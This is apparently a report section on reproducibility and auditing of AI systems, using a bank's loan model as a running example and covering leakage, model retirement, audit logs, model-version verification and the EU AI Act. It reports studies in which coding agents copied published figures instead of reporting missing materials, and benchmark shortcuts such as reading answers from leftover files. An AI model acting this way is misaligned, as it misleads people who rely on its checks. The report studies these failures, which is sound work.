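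The team treated one method run on one dataset as one experiment. An experiment passed if its output was identical to the original, or if the output differed but the same analysis led to the same conclusion. A paper was a full success if every experiment the team completed passed, and a partial success if only some did:

| What the authors had shared | Papers attempted | Full success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
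|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The results of half of the 22 papers were at least partially reproduced. The rate was 86 per cent for papers that shared both code and data, and 33 per cent for papers that shared only data.

With only seven papers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 86 per cent is wide, running from about 42 per cent to almost 100. If sharing code made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 6 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger for full successes alone, where the rates were five in seven and one in fifteen, because chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. But a paper could count as a full success without the team completing every experiment. The team completed them all in only three papers, and one of the six full successes rests on a single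 experiment out of ten.

Gundersen and colleagues also found that problems with data were the most serious obstacle. In five papers the named dataset didn't match the version online, and in four the authors had not explained how they divided the data for training and testing. The team could not reproduce any of these papers. By contrast, unspecified seeds and poorly documented code appeared only in papers the team did reproduce. Gundersen and colleagues conclude that the quality of code documentation hardly matters as long as the authors share the code. This pattern may be partly an artefact, because a team can notice an unspecified seed only if it has the code, and the team reproduced nearly all the papers with code anyway.

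The sampled papers are among the most cited in the field, and they predate both today's language models and the reproducibility checklists that the main AI conferences now use. Gundersen and colleagues think their selection probably made the success rate too high, though better sharing since then could make it too low for newer papers.

### Earlier estimates

In 2018 Gundersen and Kjensmo put the reproducibility of papers from two AI conferences at 26 per cent. They based this figure on what 400 papers documented and did not try to reproduce any of them.

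In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, writing all the code himself without looking at the authors' versions. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims, and he succeeded with 162, or 63.5 per cent. Success was closely related to how readable a paper was and whether its authors answered his emails, which suggests that many papers left out something important.

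Raff found no significant link between his success in reproducing a paper and whether its authors had released their code. This need not contradict the AAAI study, because he didn't use the code. If authors who share code also wrote clearer papers, he should have reproduced their papers more often. His result is therefore some evidence that the code itself made the difference in the AAAI study.

Gundersen and colleagues suspect that Raff's success rate of 63.5 per cent is too high, because he chose papers relevant to a software library he was writing and could learn from one method how to build the next. But his later attempts were no more successful than his earlier ones, which offers little support for the idea that such learning raised the rate.

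Sharing code does not guarantee that others can repeat a study either. Gundersen and colleagues cite three other projects that tried to run researchers' released code and managed to repeat only 25, 26 and 32 per cent of the studies.

### Data leakage

A result can also be reproducible but wrong. A common cause is data leakage. Developers estimate how well a model will handle new cases by training it on part of their data and testing it on the rest. Leakage occurs when information from the test cases reaches the training data, so the estimate is no longer fair.

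The bank could easily break this rule without noticing:

1. The bank has 50,000 past loans, and many of its customers have had several.
2. An analyst shuffles the loans and sets aside 10,000 at random as the test set. By chance, 4,000 of these belong to customers who also have loans in the training data.
3. During training, the model picks up combinations of employer, postcode and income that identify particular customers, along with whether those customers repaid.
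4. In the test, it is right about 97.5 per cent of the 4,000 loans to customers it has already seen, but only 85 per cent of the other 6,000.
5. The bank reports an accuracy of 0.4 × 97.5 + 0.6 × 85 = 90 per cent.

The model is right 85 per cent of the time for first-time applicants. An outside team that reruns the bank's code will reproduce the bank's figure of 90 per cent exactly. A team that rebuilds the model from documentation saying "set aside a fifth of the loans at random" will also get about 90 per cent, because it will repeat the leak. Only a team that keeps all of a customer's loans together, in either the training set or the test set, will find the lower figure.

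Leakage can also occur through the choice of features, as it did in the retracted study of brain scans. A related mistake is to train a model on information that will not exist when the bank makes its decision. For example, loan records might include a count of calls from the debt collection department. The count predicts default extremely well in old records because the calls began after borrowers missed payments, but it is zero for every new applicant.

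In 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a survey of leakage in fields that use machine learning as a research tool. Gundersen and colleagues cite it as evidence that irreproducible results severely affect such research. A high rate of successful reruns in those fields would be poor evidence that the findings are true, because a rerun can repeat the same leakage.

Leakage also occurs in language models when the questions and answers from a public test end up in the training data. Outsiders can't rule this out for most commercial models, because the developers don't publish the data. Gundersen and colleagues add that without the training data and code, other researchers can't establish what causes a model's behaviour and may find results about it almost impossible to reproduce.

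### Studies that used hosted models

Many researchers use hosted models, which run on the provider's servers. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers with language-model experiments from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. The team could get only five of the 18 to run. It partly reproduced two of them and could not reproduce the other three.

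Because language models give varying answers, Angermeir and colleagues ran each of the five studies up to 30 times and checked whether the published figures lay within the middle 95 per cent of their own results. Some figures were far outside that range. In one paper, GPT-4 had correctly translated 79.9 per cent of a set of Python programs into other languages, but in the new runs the range was 46 to 55 per cent. The cause is unclear, because the paper didn't include the GPT-4 version. The team had to choose one and also had to build the software environment for running the translated programs.

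Such omissions were common among the 85 papers. Eight didn't name their model, only 29 gave its temperature and only 50 gave their prompts, at least as templates. Fifty papers had no code or data, or too little to be usable. Angermeir and colleagues point out that most of the obstacles were missing scripts, unspecified software versions and bugs, which have nothing to do with language models and also cause most of the problems in other computational research. Withdrawn models were the only obstacle specific to commercial models, and they affected at least four of the 18 studies.

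That obstacle is growing. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers showing that the typical life of a hosted model has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12 months. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how much research is affected when providers retire models. They searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the 50 most used language models and found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 42 per cent of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers that mention Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after it was retired. These figures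 show how often a repeat becomes impossible, but don't measure how often one would fail. They also leave out unannounced changes to models that remain available, so the problem may be larger.

Open-weight models are a safer basis for reproducing results, but only for people who keep their own copy. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested eight open-weight models through a commercial hosting service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Sarkar then audited the study's own conclusions and found that the scores also depended on an unrecorded rule for combining results when a model had been through the same test more than once. Two equally reasonable rules gave different scores for four of the eight models, so a team with all of Sarkar's raw data but not the rule could easily have published a different table.

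Silent changes to a model are harder to establish than retirements. Angermeir and colleagues hoped to check OpenAI's promise not to make changes that affect the outputs of a dated model version, but too few of the papers recorded which version they had used. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a possible breach. The researchers used a dated version of GPT-4o to judge other AI agents and measured how far its judgements shaped the agents' preferences. In May 2026 the effect was strong on average over eight runs. In June, with the same procedure and the same dated version, it was exactly zero in all eight. The researchers consider a silent update the only plausible explanation, but this is a single case, and an undetected fault in their own software could also produce exact zeros.

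*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports that results on materials science tasks varied over time by 9 per cent for GPT-4 and 19 per cent for GPT-3.5. Those figures include ordinary variation between runs as well as the effects of any updates, so they can't show that the models changed.

The provider of a hosted model may also add text to a prompt without the researcher seeing it, so even a fully published prompt may not include everything the model received. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of papers at a conference on human-computer interaction, warns of this problem and found that 85 per cent of the papers in its sample studied closed GPT models.

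Cost limits what outsiders can check. Angermeir and colleagues budgeted 500 dollars per study. One run of part of the translation experiment cost about 30 dollars, so they stopped after 15 runs and left the rest of that study untested. Another team, in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), needed more than 3,000 requests to repeat just two parts of an earlier study and had to finish before Anthropic shut down one of the models.

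For the bank, model retirement is the most serious of these problems. If an applicant complains 18 months after a refusal, the language model that read her payslip may no longer exist. If the bank has stored the extracted income, an outside team can still reproduce every later step. Nobody can rerun the extraction, but a person can check the figure against the payslip, which matters more to the applicant.

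### AI agents that reproduce research

AI agents have become very good at rerunning other people's code. CORE-Bench, a test developed at Princeton University, gives an agent the code and data from a published paper. At the hardest level, the agent must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In 2024 the best agent scored about 20 per cent. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported a score of 78 per cent, or 95 per cent after people had corrected grading errors and removed one impossible task. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the run cost 87 dollars, about two dollars a paper.

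In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then examined the test more closely and found that an agent could take a shortcut in 20 of its 45 tasks, for example by reading the answer from a file that the original researchers had left behind. The team removed or repaired these tasks and added new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100 per cent and several others scored 97.4. Two agents also scored 100 per cent on 19 tasks that came mostly from other fields, such as physics and engineering. The shortcuts therefore had not caused the high scores.

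CORE-Bench is still easier than real verification work. Its developers chose papers whose code they had already run successfully, none of the code in the benchmark's original version took longer than 45 minutes to run, and the questions cover only selected results. To test whether agents help in more realistic conditions, Nadgir and colleagues had five evaluators try to reproduce 20 machine learning and social science papers, some with an agent and some without, in random order. The evaluators took 2.1 times as long alone as they did with the agent. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work after a person had started it. The evaluators also co-wrote the paper. Nobody checked whether the reproduced numbers were correct, so the results are evidence about speed but not accuracy.

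*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' answers on 221 tasks from 54 papers, with names and titles removed to make the published results harder to recall. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 per cent of the tasks right, and every task right in 78 per cent of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1 per cent of the tasks right, and every task right in 35.8 per cent of the papers. All but ten of the tasks used results that people had already reproduced, so the scores measure the agents' skill and not the reliability of social science.

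The ten exceptions show whether an agent can act as an independent checker. In these tasks some data or code was missing, so the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each task three times under three conditions, and these are the shares of correct answers:

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data only | 100% | 100% |
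| Code, data and the published paper | 63.3% | 90% |
| The same, plus an instruction to look for analyses that match the paper | 70% | 60% |

When the agents could read the paper, they sometimes copied the published number instead of reporting that the materials were incomplete. For Claude Code, access to the paper alone explains the increase in errors. The extra instruction made no clear difference, since the two scores, 63.3 and 70 per cent, differ by only two correct answers out of 30. For Codex, the instruction caused most of the increase. Both agents' scores across all 221 tasks rose slightly when they had the paper, so the overall scores did not reveal the problem.

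The independence of an AI rerun therefore depends on who runs the agent and what the agent has access to. If the bank runs the agent on its own computers, the rerun is an automated repeatability check. If an outside team runs it on fresh machines, with the original loan records but not the bank's reported accuracy, the rerun is as independent as one done by people. The team could also withhold a necessary file to check that the agent reports it missing.

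Rebuilding a method from its description would be a stronger check, but there is less published evidence on how well agents do it. PaperBench, a test from OpenAI, measures how well agents replicate recent machine learning papers from scratch. Alizadeh and colleagues cite a best score of 27 per cent, against 41 per cent for human experts in comparable conditions. These results are old, from a period when the best CORE-Bench scores were also below 50 per cent, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do. A more recent hint comes from Nadgir and colleagues, who found that agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95 per cent of the time, while those that gave up on it and wrote their own succeeded 68 per cent. The second group may have faced harder problems, but the gap was about the same on papers where agents had tried both approaches.

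### Which remedies work

Authors state on conference checklists whether they have shared their code, data and settings. Gundersen and colleagues cite research that found more public code after two large machine learning conferences introduced these checklists. That is useful, given how much code helped in the AAAI study, but it does not show that more results became reproducible. The conferences request code but do not require it, and in another study that Gundersen and colleagues cite, authors claimed to release their code for only 46 per cent of papers. The evidence for some other checklist items is weaker. Raff found that papers which specified their training settings were easier to reproduce, but Gundersen and colleagues found no link between the two.

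In artifact review, volunteers inspect a paper's code and data before publication. ACM gives a "Reusable" badge to artifacts that reviewers judge complete, working and well documented. When Angermeir and colleagues examined such artifacts about a year later, half did not meet the standard. Four were incomplete, three didn't work and one lacked adequate instructions. The reviews may have been too lenient, or the artifacts may have stopped working as other software changed. Most of the artifacts had not changed since the conferences, so any missing files were probably already missing during review. A badge is weak evidence that the code will run today, and it is not meant to confirm the results.

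Containers, which package code together with the software it needs, address the second of those explanations. Alizadeh and colleagues also tested their agents on social science papers from CORE-Bench, which come from a website that requires authors to specify a complete software environment. With names and titles removed, Codex fully reproduced 69 per cent of these papers, compared with 35.8 per cent of those in the main test. Claude Code's rate rose only from 78 to 81 per cent. This suggests that a well-specified environment helps a less capable checker most, although the two sets of papers differed in other ways.

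A container preserves only what is inside it. The impossible task that the Princeton team removed from CORE-Bench failed because its code downloaded data from a web address that no longer worked. Angermeir and colleagues containerized all five studies they could run but couldn't fully reproduce any of them. A container can't restore a withdrawn model or supply a model version that the original researchers didn't record. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models and archiving the weights for work that must stay reproducible for a long time, including submissions to regulators. A bank could do this for reading payslips if an open-weight model were accurate enough.

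PDPC's remedy is the replication file. None of these studies tested such files directly, but they indicate what the bank should put in one. The AAAI results support including working code and a precise account of the data, such as which loans the bank removed and how it divided the rest. The studies of hosted models support also recording the language model's exact version, prompts and settings, and keeping its outputs.

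The bank can also check cheaply whether its file is complete by giving it to an AI agent on an empty computer, without the reported results, and asking the agent to calculate the model's accuracy. If the agent has to guess how the bank divided its loans, an outside team would have to guess too.

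## What records and access make a system auditable

A complete replication file would let an outside team rebuild the bank's scoring model. An auditor may also have to find out whether the bank used that model on a particular applicant, who approved its use, and whether they had good reasons. She therefore needs records of people's decisions as well as code and data, and permission to see them.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards set in advance. Most of what makes a system auditable has to exist long before the audit begins. For example, an auditor in September cannot examine a prompt that a language model received in March unless someone saved it.

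In their account, the conditions for audit readiness include documentation, traceable data, and access to logs and details of the model. A system can meet these conditions even if nobody can explain it. The bank may not know how the language model recognises an income on a payslip, but an auditor can still check that the bank ran the approved version on the right document.

Auditors also need criteria. They can't assess whether the loan system is "fair" until someone specifies, for example, how far refusal rates may differ between men and women with the same finances. Verma and colleagues complain that AI rules are often too abstract to apply, and that existing audit frameworks differ in scope, measures and methods.

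Developers often treat documentation as slow, optional work and move on to the next project. The bank's software should therefore generate as many of the records as possible.

### Algorithms, data and design processes

Each of the three things in PDPC's definition of auditability needs its own records:

| What the auditor assesses | Records she needs | What she can conclude without them |
|---|---|---|
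| Algorithms | Code, trained models, version numbers, prompts and settings, with the dates each was in use | How today's system behaves, but not whether the same system refused last year's applicant |
| Data | Sources, processing steps, dated copies and known gaps | How accurate the model is on new test cases, but not whether its training data were sound |
| Design processes | Who approved what, on what evidence, with which conditions, and which alternatives they rejected | What the bank did, but not whether it made a reasoned choice or an oversight |

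The settings are easy to forget because they are small. The approval threshold of 10 per cent is a single number in a configuration file, but if someone lowers it to 9, the system refuses more people even though the code and both models are unchanged. If a model keeps learning after launch, each decision may come from a slightly different version, so the bank would have to save dated copies of it.

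For data, PDPC recommends recording lineage, the path that data take from their source to their final use. With this record, an auditor can trace a suspicious income back to the branch that entered it. If that branch recorded pay after tax instead of before tax, she can then trace its figures forward to every model trained on them. Counting the records before and after each step also helps her notice missing data. If the loan database holds 50,000 loans and the training file holds 46,000, she will ask about the missing 4,000 even if the analyst never mentioned deleting them.

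Sometimes nobody can establish where data came from, for instance when a supplier has mixed several sources. PDPC advises organisations to assess and manage the risk of using such data. If the bank records the gap, it does less harm, because the auditor can design a test for it.

Organisations probably lack records of design processes more often than any other kind, because no software produces them as a by-product. PDPC suggests documenting why developers chose certain features or models over others. One of its examples is Symphony AyasdiAI, whose software builds a candidate model and several challengers for American banks and automatically documents the whole selection. The banks can then explain their choice of model to the Federal Reserve. These automatic records show which models the bank compared, but people still have to write down their reasons.

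If the auditor finds no approval record for a model, she can conclude only that the bank can't demonstrate approval. Perhaps nobody approved the model, or perhaps a manager agreed to it verbally. The missing record doesn't prove misconduct, but it is enough for an adverse finding if her criteria require documented approval.

### Following one refusal through the log

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording human decisions and technical events in the same log. The log would include training runs and software changes, along with approvals, waivers (permissions to depart from a normal control) and formal statements, such as a statement that the bank may lawfully use a dataset. Each entry would give the person responsible, the reason and the versions it applies to. Ojewale and colleagues point out that many organisations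 now keep this information in a mixture of experiment trackers, configuration files and emails.

With such a log, an auditor could examine the loan system like this:

1. She picks one refusal at random, from 12 March. The entry shows an 11.2 per cent probability of default, the 10 per cent threshold, the recommendation to refuse, and the name of the loan officer who agreed.
2. The entry also identifies version 3.2 of the scoring model and its inputs, including a monthly income of 3,200 dollars. She enters the same inputs into the saved model and gets 11.2 per cent.
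3. The income came from the language model. The log gives the provider's version name, the prompt, the settings and a link to the payslip. She reads the payslip herself and finds 3,200 dollars.
4. Version 3.2 leads her to its training record, with the code, the seed and the data file. A note on the data warns that only 300 of the 46,000 loans went to temporary workers.
5. The approval for version 3.2 is dated 3 February. The head of credit risk chose it over a simpler model because it was right about 90 per cent of old applications, compared with 88. She attached a condition, that temporary workers should go straight to a loan officer without a recommendation.
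6. The auditor looks at the payslip again. The employer is a temping agency.

The system should never have scored this applicant. Every calculation was correct, but nobody had built the approval's condition into the software. The auditor discovered this because the log links the decision to the approval. She can now search for every temporary worker the system has scored since 3 February.

The log doesn't show why the engineers missed the condition, so the auditor will have to ask them. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail records the order of events but can't show that one caused another.

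### Making changes to the log detectable

An employee who notices the mistake first might delete the condition from the approval. The bank can make such edits detectable with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. Each entry's hash is calculated from that entry and the previous hash, so the entries form a chain.

A toy rule shows the principle. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from zero, and someone later changes the income from 3,200 to 2,900 dollars to make the refusal look better:

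| Entry | Original number | Original fingerprint | Number after the edit | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 3,200 | 200 | 2,900 | 900 |
| Probability of default, in tenths of a per cent | 112 | 512 | 112 | 412 |
| Loan officer's staff number | 1,430 | 014 | 1,430 | 314 |

The edit changes every later fingerprint, so an auditor who recalculates the chain will see that the stored fingerprints no longer match. The toy rule is easy to cheat, because an income of 4,200 would also give 200. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard method with about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints. It is designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

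They write that an auditor who recalculates the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but this is too optimistic for a simple chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a screening system for AI in biology, explains that someone with full control of the log can rewrite it from any point and recalculate all the later fingerprints. That person can also cut off the end, because the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. In the toy example, the first two entries still fit together after someone deletes the third.

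The remedy is to keep the latest fingerprint and the number of entries somewhere the bank can't change them. The bank could send both to its auditor every night. The only entries an insider could then rewrite undetected are those made since the last message.

A chain cannot show that the bank recorded everything or that what it recorded is true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The auditor should therefore compare the log with records that other people hold. If a credit-record company billed the bank for 1,000 searches in a week and the log contains 950 applications, she can ask about the other 50 searches.

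### Replaying the decision

In the second step of the example, the auditor replayed the scoring model and got the logged figure of 11.2 per cent. Suppose she had got 10.9 per cent instead. Without an agreed tolerance, the bank could dismiss any difference as rounding, and a suspicious auditor could treat it as tampering.

The bank can avoid this argument by measuring in advance how much the result varies when nothing has changed. If thousands of repeated runs never differ by more than 0.01 of a percentage point, a difference of 0.3 points means that the model, the inputs or the software differs from what was logged. The bank and the auditor should also agree what to do when a replay falls within the tolerance but on the other side of the threshold. The sensible answer is to treat the original case as too close for an automatic recommendation.

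A tolerance in dollars makes little sense for the language model, which may read a smudged payslip as either 3,200 or 8,200. The auditor should instead run the extraction many times and count how often the logged figure appears. If the model produces the logged figure at least 5 per cent of the time, the chance that it never appears in 100 runs is 0.6 per cent or less. Its absence would strongly suggest that something has changed, but wouldn't identify the change.

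By the time of an investigation, the provider has often changed the model, so an investigator who has only a version name usually can't verify that the model she is examining is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that investigators need what they call model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model, settings and context behind it.

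### Checking which model the provider ran

A provider could save money by secretly running a smaller model at busy times or by storing the model's numbers with fewer digits. It could also make an honest mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone detected it.

Comparing whole answers is a poor check, because one rounding difference can change the rest of the text. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this with Token-DiFR. The checker needs the prompt, the seed and a trusted copy of the model. She runs the provider's finished answer through her copy and checks each token given the provider's previous tokens, so an early difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

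Many language-model programs pick each token by giving every candidate a score, adding random noise multiplied by the temperature, and taking the highest total. The seed fixes the noise, so the checker can recreate it. She then calculates, for each token:

gap = highest total − total for the provider's token

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the next digit of an income could be 3 or 8. The model's scores are 4.00 for 3 and 3.10 for 8, and the noise adds 0.20 and 1.08. The totals are 4.20 and 4.18, so the checker's copy picks 3. If the provider's answer has 8, rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.02, though a gap of 2 would be much harder to explain.

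The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs on different hardware. In tests on three open-weight models, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the real one almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler compression, which affected only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With one model on mismatched hardware, the average gap could not reliably distinguish a sampling temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, but a measure that gave more weight to rare large gaps could.

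Karvonen and colleagues say that users must decide whether to accept differences caused by running a model with another legitimate program. For one model, such a program produced differences about as large as the subtler compression did, and the researchers left that program out of their main baseline.

A bank that rents an open-weight model could use this method today by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed. If each extraction is about 50 tokens long, 300 tokens would cover only six payslips. The bank would probably need more, because the digits on a clear payslip are so obvious that a degraded model would usually write the same ones.

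A customer of a closed model can't use Token-DiFR, because it requires the model's weights. Of the checks that *From Models to Services* (2026) compares, such a customer can run only one alone, a statistical test on repeated answers. For an open-weight model, the test compares the service's answers with those from a trusted copy. With about ten answers per prompt, it detected a typical distortion 77 per cent of the time. For a closed model, it can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones, which may reveal a change but not which model is running.

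Providers of closed models could offer zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret parts. The provider would publish a fingerprint of its weights and then prove that each answer came from them. The existing system zkLLM takes up to 15 minutes to produce each proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such systems prove the calculations of a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers. Real servers use rounded decimals, so their outputs can differ from the simplified version's, and an honest provider may then be unable to produce a proof.

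Song's alternative checks random pieces of the real calculation and allows each a small rounding error. If a share s of the work is faulty, the chance that k random checks all miss it is (1 − s)ᵏ. At the default setting, though, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 checks instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. One proof for a very small model took seven and a half minutes on a graphics processor.

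*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the overhead differently, by requiring proofs only for requests sent by an auditor. These requests look like any other customer's, and the auditor demands the proofs after the answers have arrived. The proofs measure how far the answers are from what the declared model would produce, so they also tolerate small differences caused by rounding.

All of these proofs need the provider's cooperation. Without it, the version name in the bank's log is just the provider's word.

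### What each level of access can establish

Much of an audit's value depends on what the auditor may see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (queries only), white-box access (the model's internals) and outside-the-box access (documents, data and other information about development and use). Suppose the auditor suspects that the bank's scoring model penalises applicants from certain postcodes:

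| Access | What the auditor can do | What she can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in postcode | That the postcode changes some recommendations | How many other applicants it affects, and why |
| Model internals | Examine the scoring model's calculations | How the postcode affects any applicant's score | Who chose to include it, and whether the training data were sound |
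| Documents and staff | Read training records, internal tests and approvals; interview employees | Why the bank included the postcode and whether anyone objected | Whether the live system matches the documents, unless she also tests it |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are too weak for a rigorous audit. Queries can prove that a system has a fault but can't prove that it has none. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with access to the system's internals can calculate which changes to an input would do the most damage, instead of guessing.

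Auditors still need to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls query access the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. An auditor who sees only documents might be reading about a system the bank no longer uses.

The internals are most useful when the model is small. An auditor may be able to follow the whole calculation in the bank's scoring model, but methods for interpreting the internals of large language models are imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Interviews can reveal things that neither the model nor the documents contain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists interviews about how procedures work in practice among the types of access for audits of leading AI companies. For example, the bank's policy may require loan officers to review every recommendation, but the officers may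 tell an auditor that they have 30 seconds for each.

The bank can give auditors its logs and prompts for the language model, but not the weights or training data, because it doesn't have them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the consequences with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm starts recommending a fraudulent product. The provider can trace the behaviour to corrupted training data with high confidence. The firm, which has only its own logs, reaches a conclusion with medium confidence, and an outside regulator who sees only the outputs can say little about the cause. The best time for the bank to ask for audit rights is before it signs the provider's contract.

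Auditors should report what access they had, because a finding of no discrimination is much weaker evidence after 200 queries than after a month with the training data.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act will make much of this record-keeping a legal duty for some systems. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

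If the bank built its loan system itself and lends in the EU, its main duties will be these:

| Duty | Articles | Meaning for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | 10 | Examine the training data for errors, gaps and bias |
| Technical documentation | 11 and 18 | Describe the system before launch, keep the description up to date, and retain it for ten years |
| Logging | 12, 19 and 26 | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months |
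| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Reach an appropriate level of both, and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults |
| Serious incidents | 26 and 73 | Report them to the authorities |

If a bank keeps its logs for only six months, an applicant who complains 18 months after a refusal might find that the log has gone. Banks have to keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires, which may mean a longer period, but the bank would be wise to keep them until after its deadline for complaints. The Act doesn't set a numerical standard for robustness, so the bank has to choose its own tests and tolerances.

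The Act also does not require an independent audit of every high-risk system. Verma and colleagues expect most developers to certify their own systems, with outside assessment required only for certain kinds, such as some biometric systems. The bank will therefore have to be ready for an audit, although one may never take place.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Companies often object that audits would expose their trade secrets. PDPC and ALTAI, the European self-assessment list, both state that auditability doesn't necessarily require a company to publish its intellectual property. This addresses only public disclosure, and an auditor may still need to see the secrets.

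Casper and colleagues describe three ways to limit the risk of leaks. Auditors can run their analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the model. They can work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can bind them to confidentiality, as they do financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that the company's employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

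To link logs across companies, Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers. The language model's provider would give the bank a signed reference to an entry in the provider's log, with the model's version and a fingerprint of its weights. An auditor could later confirm that the two logs match without seeing the weights.

These measures address a company's fear of leaks well. They don't help when a company wants to avoid scrutiny, and Verma and colleagues warn that some use trade secrecy to do so. If a company refuses even a supervised inspection on its own premises, its claim that it is protecting secrets is weak.

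Privacy is a harder problem, because a good log of loan decisions is also a detailed file on every applicant. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal information as possible and keeping the full documents elsewhere under stricter control. But the bank may have to erase an applicant's data, and deleting an entry would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for AI agents, solves this by calculating the chain from fingerprints of the data, so the operator can later erase the data without breaking the chain.

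The fingerprints can reveal the data. An income has so few plausible values that anyone could fingerprint every whole number up to 30,000 and look for a match. The bank should add a long random number to each income before fingerprinting it, and destroy that number when it erases the income. After that, the log still proves that the bank refused someone on 12 March, but nobody can replay the decision. The bank can't have both complete erasure and complete auditability, so it has to decide when erasure becomes more important.

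Storage is a minor expense. If the bank handles 1,000 applications a day and writes 20 one-kilobyte entries for each, the log grows by about 7 gigabytes a year, excluding the payslips. Staff time costs much more, and the burden is greatest for small companies. Verma and colleagues cite interviews with 23 European start-ups and small firms, which expected the standards under the AI Act to burden them disproportionately. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems in general and that the postponement only delays the problem.

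The objection has some force for a small firm whose system does little harm when it fails, but less for a bank that decides who gets a loan. Following PDPC's advice to concentrate on the features that affect people most would also save the bank money, because it could keep full records for recommendations and approvals of new models, and much less detailed ones for the chatbot that gives branch opening hours.

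## What audits of AI systems have shown

Good records make an audit possible, but how much it reveals depends on what the auditor measures and is allowed to publish. Most of the public evidence comes from hiring tools in New York City and, more recently, from the largest AI companies.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

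The required calculation is short, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, and does the same for combinations such as Asian women. She then compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

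Suppose a similar law covered loans, and a bank's system recommended approval for 500 of 1,000 men and 360 of 800 women. The approval rates are 50 and 45 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.9. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

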